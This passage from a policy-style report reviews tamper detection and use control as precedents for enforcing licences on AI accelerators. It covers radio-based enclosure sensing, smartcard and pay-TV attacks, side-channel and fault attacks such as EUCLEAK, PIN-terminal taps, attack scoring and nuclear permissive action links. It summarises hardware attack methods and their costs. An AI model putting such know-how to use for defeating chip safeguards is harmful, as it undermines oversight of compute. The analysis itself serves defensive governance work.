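Ageing causes the same problem more slowly. Immler and colleagues repeatedly dried covers at 110 °C and exposed them to 90 °C at 85% humidity. Most values returned to within 0.4 femtofarads of where they started, but some in the unsecured folded edges did not. They did not age the measuring circuit. They suggest that an old device could be re-enrolled, which means it would measure its cover again and use the new values as its reference. A cheating owner could abuse this procedure, as with the revival of IBM's erased cards, so someone else would have to control it.

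### Radio waves inside a case

A mesh has to surround whatever it protects, which is difficult with a whole server. Radio waves spread through the inside of a metal case without any wrapping. *Enclosure-PUF*, a talk by Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte at the 35th Chaos Communication Congress, presented a way to protect secrets in ordinary computers based on how these waves travel, with no circuit for detecting attacks or deleting data.

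*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that monitors the case continuously. It replaces the mesh but still needs a battery, because the system has to treat any loss of power as possible tampering.

One antenna inside the case transmits and another receives. The waves bounce off the walls and components, and the reflections strengthen the signal at some frequencies and weaken it at others. The resulting pattern serves as a fingerprint of the interior. The system records a reference pattern at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and compares later measurements with it. If *a* is the signal strength now and *b* is the strength in the reference, the deviation at one frequency is

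*d* = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²)

The deviation is 0 if nothing has changed and 0.2 if the strength has halved. The system averages *d* over the frequencies and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold.

Staat and colleagues tested this with a robot that lowered metal needles through ready-made holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep. They then ran a ten-day test on a working Dell server, switching its processors between idle and full load about every three hours. For this test, the needle was 1 millimetre thick and went in 40 millimetres. To reduce false alarms, the researchers first observed the untouched server and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most.

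With a laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, without any false alarms. With radio chips costing less than $5, it detected the needle at 90 to 108. These results look better than they are, for two reasons. First, all 117 positions were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The lid had 170 usable holes, and if the system had missed the needle at the other 53, its detection rate with the laboratory instrument would have been about two-thirds. Second, the researchers set the threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms in the data they had collected, so the absence of false alarms was guaranteed and doesn't show how many there would be in the following month.

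### What a single fan can do

Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, measured the trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms more directly. They inserted a needle 0.3 millimetres thick to a depth of 20 millimetres in a desktop computer with 250 holes. With a signal 7 gigahertz wide, the system detected the needle at every position. A signal that wide may break radio regulations, but with a signal 20 megahertz wide at one frequency, the system missed 77% of the insertions.

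The researchers then added a panel of 64 small reflectors, each of which can switch between two states to change how the waves travel through the case. An algorithm can search for a setting in which a moving fan hardly affects the signal. The results below are for a 20-megahertz signal at a different frequency.

| Panel setting | Fan | Threshold set with | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
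| Random | Off | Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | Fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Optimised | Off | Fan off | 0% | 25% |
| Optimised | On | Fan off | 2% | 20% |
| Optimised | On | Fan on | 0% | 23% |

With random settings, starting the fan made the system nearly useless. At the original threshold, most measurements of the untouched computer set off an alarm. Raising the threshold stopped the false alarms, but the system then missed three-quarters of the needles. The optimised panel almost removed the effect of the fan, but at best the system still missed about one needle in five. A false-alarm rate of 2% per measurement would also be far too high for a device that measures itself continuously and destroys its keys when an alarm goes off.

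The panel also helps against an attacker who transmits a signal to mask the intrusion, because the attacker doesn't know the panel's current setting. In a simulated attack of this kind, the system missed fewer than 10% of the needles at the most favourable frequencies.

### Conditions in an AI server

None of these experiments involved an AI server. An AI accelerator can produce a kilowatt or more of heat, which has to leave through the enclosure. The test board under the 2019 cover carried little more than its measuring circuit, which used 0.6 watts. In the temperature tests, a climate chamber heated the cover from outside, and the researchers had not yet sealed the assembly in resin. Their correction for heat subtracts the average change in each group of values, so it may work less well if a hot chip warms one part of the cover much more than another. They did not report any vibration tests.

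The radio experiments came closer to the conditions in an AI server, since they used working computers with fans. But the server in the 2021 test was an old model with two processors and no accelerators, and its processor temperature varied by only a little over 20 °C. Staat and colleagues note that a real device would have to survive humidity, mechanical shocks and shipping temperatures. The 2025 experiments compared measurements with and without a needle and included no long run. In both studies the measuring equipment was outside the case, where an attacker could have reached it. Neither study tested liquid cooling, with its pumps and moving fluid, or the thick bundles of power and data cables that enter an AI server.

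Repairs would also be difficult. No one, including the legitimate owner, can service the electronics inside the 2019 cover, so a failed component would mean replacing the whole unit. A technician can open a radio-sensing case and then record a new reference, but the system would treat whatever was inside at that moment as normal.

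## Smartcards and payment terminals: devices in the attacker's hands

A smartcard is a plastic card with a small processor that stores secret keys and computes with them. Bank cards, phone SIMs and pay-television cards are all smartcards. The card is too thin for the battery and wrapping that protect IBM's coprocessors, so nearly all of the protection has to be in the chip. The card also stays with its holder, in a pocket or living room, where nobody supervises it.

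The risk of leaving a card in its holder's hands depends on what the holder could gain by attacking it. Kömmerling and Kuhn, in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (1999), note that the owner of a bank card already has all the access its keys provide, and that the bank can easily cancel stolen keys. The holder of a pay-television card has more to gain, because an altered card could unlock unpaid channels. The card therefore has to enforce the broadcaster's rule against its holder. An AI chip with an operating licence would have to do the same, which makes pay television its closest precedent.

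### How pirates broke pay television

A pay-TV broadcaster scrambles its signal, and a card in each subscriber's decoder helps unscramble the channels on that subscription. Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance* describes an early design in which every card started with all channels enabled, and the broadcaster sent signals to switch off those the subscriber had not paid for. Some subscribers prevented these signals from changing the card's memory, so they could cancel their subscriptions and keep watching. Later cards made this harder because the chip itself generated the voltage needed to change the memory. The licences that O'Gara and colleagues discuss for AI chips avoid the problem, because a chip that receives no new licence slows down or stops.

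Pirates also attacked the chips themselves. Kömmerling and Kuhn report that from around 1994 pirates reverse-engineered almost every type of smartcard processor used in European pay television, and later those in American and Asian systems. The pirates' customers needed no skill, since they could buy a cloned card containing the stolen secrets.

The industry responded by changing its security processors several times. Card designers also began storing many keys and variants of the encryption algorithm on each card. The broadcaster switched between them every few weeks, so someone observing the chip would see only the ones in use. Mondex, an electronic cash scheme, planned to introduce new card chips every two years, according to a London *Telegraph* report that Z.B. (1996) posted to a mailing list. Such plans are realistic because cards are cheap and easy to mail. Nobody could replace a fleet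 of AI accelerators that way, so a flaw in their circuits might last as long as the chips are worth running.

### Opening the chip

Anderson and Kuhn use a scale of attackers, proposed by IBM engineers, that runs from clever outsiders with modest equipment, through knowledgeable insiders, to funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists. A senior government agency official told them that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent and that designers can at most impose cost and delay.

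The main example, an attack on the DS5002FP, needed only a clever outsider. Dallas Semiconductor made this battery-backed processor, and manufacturers used it in payment terminals and pay-TV systems. A European signals security agency had called the series the most secure processors on general sale. Working in a student laboratory, Kuhn extracted all the secrets of some of the pay-TV systems in less than three months, using a personal computer and about $300 of other equipment. He did not have to defeat the chip's physical protection, because the chip encrypted data in external memory only one byte at a time. Encrypting larger blocks would remove this weakness from a new chip, but not from chips already sold.

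Invasive attacks, in which the attacker opens the package and reaches the circuits, cost more. Kömmerling and Kuhn put the price of a complete workstation for probing a chip at tens of thousands of dollars, or less than $10,000 if built from second-hand parts. Finer circuits may require a focused ion beam, which cuts and redraws the lines on a chip with a stream of charged atoms. Anderson and Kuhn put the price of such a machine at several million dollars in 1996. Three years later, Kömmerling and Kuhn put it at less than half a million and reported that many companies rented out time on one for a few hundred dollars an hour. They saw no really effective short-term protection against a carefully planned attack with this tool.

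An invasive attack takes hours or weeks and destroys the card's packaging, but it can help attackers break thousands of other cards. Kömmerling and Kuhn had often seen pirates take one card apart to learn how it worked and then use that knowledge to design a cheaper attack that left the card intact. Once prepared, the cheaper attack could usually be repeated within seconds on any card with the same processor and software.

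Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist, showed in 2010 that chips with much finer circuits could also be opened. He attacked an Infineon Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores keys in personal computers. Robertson (2010), in *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked*, cites an estimate that as many as 100 million computers and servers contained such modules, counting all makers. Tarnovsky needed about six months, a specialised laboratory and many sample chips. IOActive's *Blackhat TPM Talk Follow-up* (2011) adds that he spent four of those months on obstacles common to any chip of that generation, so the next target would take less time. By press accounts, he needed another six hours to extract a key from the related chip in an Xbox 360 games console. Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, but that independent tests had found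 it too difficult to affect many users.

### Attacks that leave the chip intact

A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes. Kocher (1998) announced that his team had used these variations to attack many smartcards and had found every one vulnerable. He did not believe that any card on the market was immune. *Differential Power Analysis*, by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, describes the statistical technique in full. One measurement contains too much random noise to reveal a key, but averaging a thousand measurements reduces the noise about 32-fold (the square root of 1,000) and leaves the part that depends on the key unchanged. *Resistance against Differential Power Analysis* (1999) reports that as few as 1,000 encryptions were enough to recover a key for DES, the cipher most banks then used.

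Fault attacks disturb the chip instead of measuring it. Kömmerling and Kuhn found that briefly disturbing the clock signal was the simplest and most practical method. In 2002, Skorobogatov and Anderson showed in *Optical Fault Induction Attacks* that light can also cause faults. A transistor conducts when light falls on it, and they exploited this with a flashgun bought second-hand for $30. They developed techniques for changing any single bit in a microcontroller's static RAM, and one wrong bit may be enough to make the chip accept what it should refuse.

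By the 2020s chipmakers had worked on these problems for two decades, and certification laboratories routinely tested for them. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, nevertheless found a side channel in Infineon's cryptographic software that had gone unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels. One step in producing a digital signature took slightly different amounts of time depending on a secret value, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed the differences. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. He needed a few minutes with the opened device and then about 24 hours of computation, and he thought further work could cut the computation to less than one hour. In 2021 his company, NinjaLab, had published a similar attack on Google's Titan login key, which used another manufacturer's chip. That attack took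 about 10 hours of access to the key.

Yubico had already replaced the Infineon software in new YubiKeys from May 2024. NinjaLab reported that Infineon had a patch too, but that as far as NinjaLab knew, the patch had not yet passed a certification evaluation. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) announced new firmware for another affected login key and rated the flaw's severity at only 4.9 out of 10. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes the security company NCC Group's work on reproducing EUCLEAK, which it took up in late 2024 at someone else's request.

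Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, because an attacker would have to get hold of the device and would need expensive equipment and considerable skill. This is good advice for login keys, but it offers little reassurance about AI chips, because the attacker would already own the device and could probably afford the equipment.

### Defences without a battery

A smartcard can't erase its keys while it is switched off, so an attacker can disable the erasing circuit before supplying power, as Kömmerling and Kuhn explain. Some cards make themselves inoperable if they detect an attack while running. An attacker may then need a large number of sample cards, according to ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the European Union's guide to rating attacks on such chips.

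Sensors for voltage, clock frequency, temperature and light trigger the card's response to tampering, but they also cause false alarms. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of smartcard processors with a circuit that detected an unusually slow clock. The clock fluctuated so much at startup that the circuit constantly raised false alarms, so the card's operating system stopped using it. Application programmers could still turn it on, but few did. For similar reasons, many voltage sensors did not react to very brief changes, which attackers then exploited.

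Some chips also have a shield, a sensing mesh like the one around IBM's cards but built into the chip's top metal layer. Kömmerling and Kuhn found surprising mistakes in the shields of real products. The worst was that a broken mesh only set a warning flag and relied on the card's software to erase the memory. An attacker who had opened the chip would often have already stopped that software.

Their remedy was to make the chip depend on its own sensors. In their design for a clock sensor, the chip triggers the sensor every time it starts and needs the resulting signal to finish starting up, so it does not start if someone has disabled the sensor. To get around this, an attacker would have to make many changes to the circuit instead of cutting one line. The same principle would suit an AI chip, whose owner could otherwise look for the one wire that carries the shutdown signal and cut it.

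Masking protects against power analysis. For each secret bit, the chip generates a random bit and flips the secret bit if the random one is 1. It then processes the masked bit and the random bit separately. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so averaging measurements of either one alone reveals nothing about the secret. An attacker can still combine measurements of both, but this takes many more of them. In simple models, the number of measurements needed grows with the square of the noise without masking and with the fourth power with one mask. If the noise is ten times as strong as the signal, one mask raises the number from hundreds to tens of thousands.

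The chips in the EUCLEAK attack did disguise the vulnerable value, but Roche's later conference slides, *EUCLEAK*, describe a mask of only 32 bits. That allows about four billion possibilities, which is not many for a computer.

Chips can also vary their timing. Kömmerling and Kuhn proposed a clock that skips beats at random, so that an attacker can't predict when a given instruction will run. In 1,000 beats of the external clock, the chip would almost certainly execute between 200 and 300 of them, so it would run at about a quarter of the speed. This was acceptable in a smartcard because most cards already slowed the external clock down.

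To protect against faults, the chip performs a calculation or comparison twice and continues only if the results agree. If a disturbance succeeds once in 100 attempts, two independent disturbances both succeed only once in 10,000. Repeating the check helps less if one disturbance can affect both, so designers try to make the two checks differ in timing and method.

All these defences slow the chip or take up area on it. An AI accelerator could practically include them in the small circuit that checks licences, but hardly in the thousands of arithmetic units that do the computation. The connection between the checking circuit and those units would therefore need its own protection.

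### Scoring an attack

Smartcard evaluators have a method for estimating how hard it would be to attack a chip. They work under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. A laboratory tries to break the chip, and a certification body reviews the result. Smartcards got their own table for scoring attacks because attack methods were developing extremely quickly and a powerful attack was not necessarily costly, according to slides from CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory.

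Under ENISA's guide, evaluators assign points for the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, the confidential knowledge of the design it requires, the number of sample chips and the equipment. They score each factor twice, once for identification (discovering the attack and demonstrating it once) and once for exploitation (repeating it on another chip with the discoverer's instructions). A further factor, for special test samples, counts only towards identification.

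The table below rates an attack on an imaginary type of chip in which each chip has its own key. One expert spends more than a month finding a side channel, using equipment that costs between €10,000 and €200,000 and documents that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement. A competent technician can then extract the key from another chip in less than a day.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
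|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month | 5 | Less than a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Restricted | 2 | Public | 0 |
| Sample chips | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized | 3 | Specialized | 4 |
| Total | | 15 | | 9 |

The sum is 24 points. A chip needs 16 points to count as resistant to attackers with "basic" potential, 21 for "enhanced-basic", 25 for "moderate" and 31 for "high", so this one resists attackers only up to the enhanced-basic level. CENELEC's *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for smartcard platforms, requires security at the moderate or high level, so the imaginary chip would fail.

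Suppose the designers improve the chip so that each extraction takes an expert several weeks with equipment costing more than €200,000. Identification then scores 17 points and exploitation 16, and the total of 33 puts the chip in the top category. If the stolen key had been a master key shared by all the chips, the attack would normally get no points for exploitation, because the instructions could include the key. The original attack would then score 15, too low for any rating.

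The method has a weakness for governing AI chips, because it adds the scores for identification and exploitation together. An attack would score 29 points for identification if it took several specialists more than four months and required critical design information, over 100 samples and several kinds of very expensive equipment. If an amateur could then repeat it in less than an hour with ordinary tools, exploitation would add only 2 points, but the chip would still reach the top category with 31. A government that wanted to unlock 10,000 accelerators would have to do the identification work only once, and could then unlock each chip easily. A rule for AI chips would therefore need a separate minimum score for exploitation.

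Evaluators also have limited time. ENISA expects testing a new smartcard chip to take about three person-months and says an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. Tarnovsky spent twice as long on one chip. An AI accelerator is far more complicated than a smartcard, so an evaluation of the same length would examine a much smaller part of it.

### Tamper response on the shop counter

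A PIN terminal reads a customer's bank card and takes the PIN. Shops use tens of millions of terminals, many of which cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Like IBM's coprocessors, they typically have a battery-backed tamper response. Manufacturers can therefore supply some form of tamper response cheaply and in very large numbers.

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined two widely used and certified terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, and found that an attacker could record customers' card details and PINs on both without setting off the tamper response. According to ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*, an attack should have cost $25,000, but the researchers needed "just a bent paperclip, a needle, a short length of wire" and some ingenuity. With practice, making the connection took minutes.

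The sensors mostly worked as intended and protected the terminal's own keys, but the data a thief wanted travelled along a poorly protected line between the card and the terminal. According to the University of Cambridge's project page, neither the card details nor the PIN were encrypted on that line. With both, a thief could make a counterfeit magnetic-stripe card and withdraw cash wherever machines still accepted one. Encrypting the exchange would have made the line much less useful to tap. Each part of the system passed its own test, but nobody had made sure that the parts together protected the customer.

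In a later article, *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009) blamed both the design and the certification process, which should have caught the problem. Terminal manufacturers chose and paid the laboratories that evaluated their products, so a laboratory known for strictness risked losing customers to a more lenient one. The evaluation reports were confidential, so shops and cardholders could not check the work, even though cardholders could lose money if it was bad.

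The labels were also confusing. British banks accepted terminals that a laboratory had evaluated using Common Criteria methods but that the national certification body, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had not certified, and a buyer could easily mistake an evaluated terminal for a certified one. The researchers reported their findings in November 2007 and later put questions to GCHQ, Visa, the payments association APACS and the two manufacturers, all of whom replied except Ingenico.

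The payment industry's rules have since become more demanding. Its standard for terminals, now called PCI PTS, expresses the required difficulty of an attack in points instead of dollars, on a scale similar to the one for smartcards. It sets a separate minimum for exploitation, which closes the gap described above, and it rates the card reader separately from the rest of the terminal. Approvals also expire, so a manufacturer can't keep selling new terminals indefinitely under an old approval. It is unclear how much the 2008 study contributed to these changes. Manufacturers still pay the laboratories that evaluate their terminals.

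This arrangement would be riskier for AI chips. Banks lose money to card fraud, so they have some reason to demand good terminals. A strict usage rule would restrict a chipmaker's customers, so they might prefer a chip that enforced it weakly. If the chipmaker also chose the laboratory, neither the seller nor the buyer would have much reason to want a thorough test. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the laboratory itself and paying it from a levy on chip sales.

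### One device or all of them

A thief who puts a tap on a PIN terminal gets the details of cards used in that shop, and has to visit another shop to get more. Pay-TV pirates could extract a secret once and sell it in any number of cloned cards. EUCLEAK falls between these cases because the same flaw affected a whole family of chips, but each device had its own keys, so an attacker would have to measure every device separately.

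ENISA illustrates the difference with two cards. An attack that takes a week is useless against a card that contains only its own keys if the operator deactivates them within days of a reported loss. If the card contains keys for the whole system, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Anderson and Kuhn therefore advise designers to use public-key cryptography, which reduces the number of universal secrets, ideally to a few certification keys that the issuer can guard closely. They also recommend that a system should survive the loss of a moderate number of devices.

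Individual keys help less if the chip's holder is the attacker. A regulator can cancel an AI chip's key only after learning that someone has extracted it, and an altered chip may not need the key anyway. The main protection is then the cost of repeating the attack. A simple formula gives the average cost of each unlocked chip:

cost per chip = *F* / *N* + (*a* + (1 − *s*) × *V*) / *s*

Here *F* is the cost of discovering the attack, *N* is the number of chips unlocked, *a* is the cost of one attempt, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. A failed attempt ruins a chip worth *V*.

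Suppose that discovery costs $10 million, each attempt costs $2,000 and every attempt succeeds. Someone with 100 chips would pay $102,000 per chip, which is probably not worthwhile. Someone with 10,000 chips would pay only $3,000 per chip. Now suppose that the tamper response works half of the time, ruining a $30,000 accelerator each time. The owner of 10,000 chips would then pay $36,000 for each success, more than the price of another chip. An imperfect tamper response can therefore still deter a large owner, as long as attackers can't learn to avoid it. If all the chips shared one secret, the cost per chip of attempts and ruined accelerators would almost disappear, because nobody would need to open another chip after the first success.

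The high price of AI chips gives them one advantage over smartcards. Pirates could afford to ruin a great many cards while learning how to attack them. For a chip sold in large numbers, ENISA does not consider an attack practical if discovering it takes 2,000 or more samples. At $30,000 each, that many accelerators would cost $60 million. Few criminals could pay this, but a government or one of the largest AI companies could.

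## Permissive action links: use control in nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock meant to stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States has used PALs since the early 1960s. Their designers had a superpower's budget and strong reason to spend it, because a single failure could kill hundreds of thousands of people. The detailed designs are secret, so public knowledge comes from declassified documents, official histories and outsiders' inferences.

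### Weapons on allied soil

In the 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons in Western Europe to deter a Soviet invasion and assigned some to its NATO allies' forces. Under American law only the president could decide to use them, but little prevented an ally from using them without permission. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) describes a visit to a West German airbase in late 1960 by Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew saw German fighter-bombers loaded with American bombs and asked a young American sentry what he would do if the pilots tried to take off without permission. The sentry wasn't sure, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs.

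Engineers already had a better option. Sandia National Laboratories' *A History of Exceptional Service in the National Interest* dates the introduction of the PAL to the same year. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to allied forces until plans for installing PALs were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and a memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible aims for the locks, from easiest to hardest. A lock could stop a single deranged person. It could satisfy the legal and political requirements for American control. It could prevent unauthorised use by American or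 allied troops during a crisis or battle. It could also make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner wrote that the last aim could not be met without further development, because the weapon would have to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock, which is a form of tamper response. An overt adversary who owns an AI chip presents much the same problem.

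The memo set out five programmes. The smallest would have cost $2.9 million and covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft ready for immediate take-off. The largest would cost $23.4 million and cover all the weapons assigned to NATO, with completion estimated for August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest, and the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) followed the next March. Even this programme had no specific lock for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that troops might have taken close to the front line. Its small size made a lock difficult to fit.

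### Always and never

Sandia National Laboratories, which developed PALs, made a documentary called *Always/Never*. The title refers to American leaders' demands that a nuclear weapon always work when the president orders its use and never detonate because of an accident, a fault, a human mistake or malice.

A lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it could also stop the weapon from working when its use is authorized, because the lock might break or the code might not arrive. Wiesner reported general agreement that the equipment was so simple that it would not make the weapons less reliable. He treated delivering the codes as a problem of communication and management, which could be simple or very complex depending on how high in the chain of command the codes were kept.

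The second kind of failure is more dangerous because it can affect many weapons at once. If each lock in a force of 1,000 missiles has a one-in-a-thousand chance of jamming, the commander loses the use of one missile on average. But if a single message carries the code for all of them and an enemy destroys the transmitter, the commander may lose the use of the entire force. A licensing system for AI chips would have a similar weakness if all its chips renewed their licenses through one server.

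Wiesner's safeguard was that headquarters could release the combinations to the American officers guarding the weapons. The weapons would then be as ready for use as they had been without locks, and no better controlled. The locks could therefore provide strict control or almost none, depending on who had the combinations.

### From combination locks to devices with many codes

The first locks were mechanical combination locks with three or four digits. In some later versions, the combination could be split between two people so that each knew only half. Missiles and bombs then received electromechanical switches with a four-digit code, which the crew of some aircraft could enter from the cockpit. Later models used six digits, and the most recent publicly known type uses twelve.

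Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, pieced together how PALs developed from published books, technical reports and documents he requested from the government. He is a computer scientist who has never held a security clearance. In his account, newer PALs contain a microprocessor and respond to several kinds of code. Different codes can arm different groups of weapons, and others test the device or change its codes. Headquarters can use group codes to release some weapons while the rest stay locked, but one leaked code could unlock a whole group until someone changes it.

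A PAL of this kind permanently disables its weapon after too many wrong codes. This makes a short code much harder to guess. If the limit were ten tries, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code and a 1 in 100 billion chance of guessing a twelve-digit one. But a saboteur or a confused soldier could also ruin a working weapon by entering too many wrong codes. An AI chip would not need such a limit for its licences, because a digital signature is far too long to guess.

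Some later devices also accept a command to disable the weapon, which troops could use if they were about to lose their base. An authorized person makes that decision, whereas limits on wrong codes and responses to intrusion work automatically and can be triggered by mistake.

### Control as part of how the weapon works

Some car radios have a front panel that the driver can remove and take home. The radio doesn't work without the panel, and a thief who steals the rest has no lock to break. A padlock would give weaker protection, because a thief who cut it off would have a complete radio.

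Early PALs were closer to the padlock, because engineers attached them to the weapon's existing circuits. The engineers recognised that a skilled person might get around them. Wiesner recommended building an electronic lock into the electronics of all future weapons. *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1987 book by Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, describes how scientists at the Livermore laboratory began work in 1961 on a system that made the weapon unusable if anyone interfered with its PAL. By 1964 the scientists had shown that the approach worked, and later PALs included it. A weapon disabled this way has to go back to the factory.

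Stein and Feaver also reported a belief that even someone with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate it without the code. This is a much stronger claim than anyone has made for a commercial security module. But outsiders can't check it, and most of the people who could judge it had designed or bought the system.

Bellovin admits that he still knows nothing definite about how PALs work, but he infers three properties from the published safety literature. The protected part does its job without relying on the rest of the weapon. It does not contain the vital secret, so taking it apart would not reveal how to arm the weapon. It also interrupts something that every weapon of its class needs to work. His advice to computer security engineers is to "find the One True Mandatory Path — and block it."

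He considers two ways of doing this. The lock could control a physical connection, in which case the barrier around that connection has to keep intruders out. Or it could encrypt information that the weapon needs, which would protect the weapon even if someone opened it. He found no public evidence that PALs use the second method to control detonation itself. He adds that this method gives high assurance only if the encrypted information is complex. Similarly, removing a panel from a radio does little to protect it if any electronics shop sells a replacement.

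On an AI chip, a licence could use the second method by containing the key to the chip's firmware, rather than only a signature for the chip to check. But the owner might still write replacement firmware, because the arithmetic that AI models need is publicly known.

A weapon also needs to stay locked only until the president orders its use. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes American nuclear command and control as focused on preventing unauthorised use before that point. A licensed AI chip would run for years with decrypted firmware inside it, so its owner would have far longer to copy the firmware.

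### Strong links and weak links

Weapon designers apply a similar principle to accidents. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an official history, treats safety, security and use control as separate disciplines. PALs are meant to stop people from using a weapon without authorization, and separate safety devices guard against fires, crashes and faults.

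A strong link is a sturdy switch that keeps electrical energy away from the parts that would set off the weapon. It closes only when it receives a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A weak link is a component that the weapon needs to detonate, but that designers build to fail permanently under moderate stress, such as a capacitor that stops working at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, the weak link should fail before the strong link does, so that the weapon can no longer detonate by the time heat damages the strong link.

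Designers can also put two strong links in a row. If each has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing dangerously in an accident, and the failures are independent, the chance that both do so is less than one in a million. For the failures to be independent, the links must not share a weakness that a single fire or crash could expose.

Designers could make an AI chip fail in the same order, so that extreme cold or abnormal voltage disables some part the chip needs for computation before it disables the circuit that enforces the rule. Kömmerling and Kuhn proposed a related design for smartcards, in which the card cannot start without its clock sensor.

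The parallel has limits. Strong and weak links are designed for accidents, whereas an attacker may deliberately look for a condition that destroys the strong link before the weak link. The signal that closes a strong link also doesn't have to be secret, unlike a PAL code, because it only has to differ from anything a fire or a short circuit might produce. Ruining a warhead in a fire is justified if it prevents a nuclear explosion. But if the cooling failed in a data centre, weak links that responded to heat could permanently destroy thousands of chips that would otherwise have recovered.

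Even safety measures against nuclear accidents met opposition. In the early 1970s two Sandia scientists, Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy, showed officials circuit boards that had burned in weapon accidents. According to Burr, military officials responded that the weapons were already safe enough, and the briefing took years to affect deployed weapons. In the 1980s the Navy rejected a less sensitive explosive for its W88 warhead. The explosive would have added weight, which meant a shorter range or fewer warheads on each missile.

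### Resistance to the locks

The armed forces strongly opposed PALs at first. Bellovin writes that officers resented the suggestion that the American military could not be trusted, and feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable. The original name, "prohibited action link", probably added to the resentment. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) adds that many senior generals disliked Kennedy, whom they considered inexperienced and too liberal, and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. Bellovin argues that they misread it, since the original concern was with host countries and with bases that Soviet-bloc forces might overrun.

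The generals came to accept PALs because the locks also let them place weapons near the front line without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Data-centre owners might similarly accept tamper response more readily if it also protected their own models from theft.

Installing PALs took a long time, even though they had political backing at the highest level and the government owned every weapon. Some weapons in Greece or Turkey had no PAL in 1974, ten years after the completion date in Wiesner's memo. In 1981, about half of the PALs in use were still mechanical combination locks, and missile submarines received a use-control system only in the 1990s.

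### The eight zeros

Kennedy's order covered weapons in NATO commands, so it did not apply to the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on fitting the missile with PALs until a feasibility report was ready. The Minuteman force later grew to 1,000 missiles, and crews in its launch centres had to set an eight-digit code on a panel before the missiles would accept a launch command.

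Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, alleged in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force responsible for the missiles, had set this code to eight zeros. In his account, SAC worried more about obstacles to a wartime launch than about an unauthorised one. The military denied the story when the House Armed Services Committee asked about it, replying that such a code "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM" (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014).

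Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 manual states that the switches on the panel were normally set to 00000000. The launch checklist had no step for entering a different code, and a crew member turned a switch to unlock the missiles. SAC's official history for 1977 describes a programme to remove the code from the launch centres and install new panels. After that, the crew had to wait for a code that came with the launch order, and the 1978 manual includes a step for entering it.

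The manual alone does not prove that the zeros remained in place during a launch, since "normally" might refer only to peacetime. For that claim, Blair relies on the checklist and on his own and other crew members' memories. The official history is stronger evidence that, before the change, the code was in the same room as the people it was supposed to restrain, which matters more than what the digits were. The code therefore added almost no protection beyond what the rule requiring two people to be present already provided.

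Accounts also differ on why the practice ended. Bellovin credits Blair's warnings to Congress. Blair himself says that SAC wanted to save money by having fewer crews and to let one crew member sleep during a shift, so it needed a technical substitute for the second person on watch. The official history supports Blair's explanation.

An inspector who visited a launch centre in 1973 would have found a working code panel, but would have had to ask who knew the code to learn how little the panel controlled. A licensing mechanism on AI chips could also work but control little if a regulator issued licences that lasted for years, or let operators keep a stock of them in case the connection failed. Operators would have sensible reasons to ask for both.

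### Few weapons, many chips

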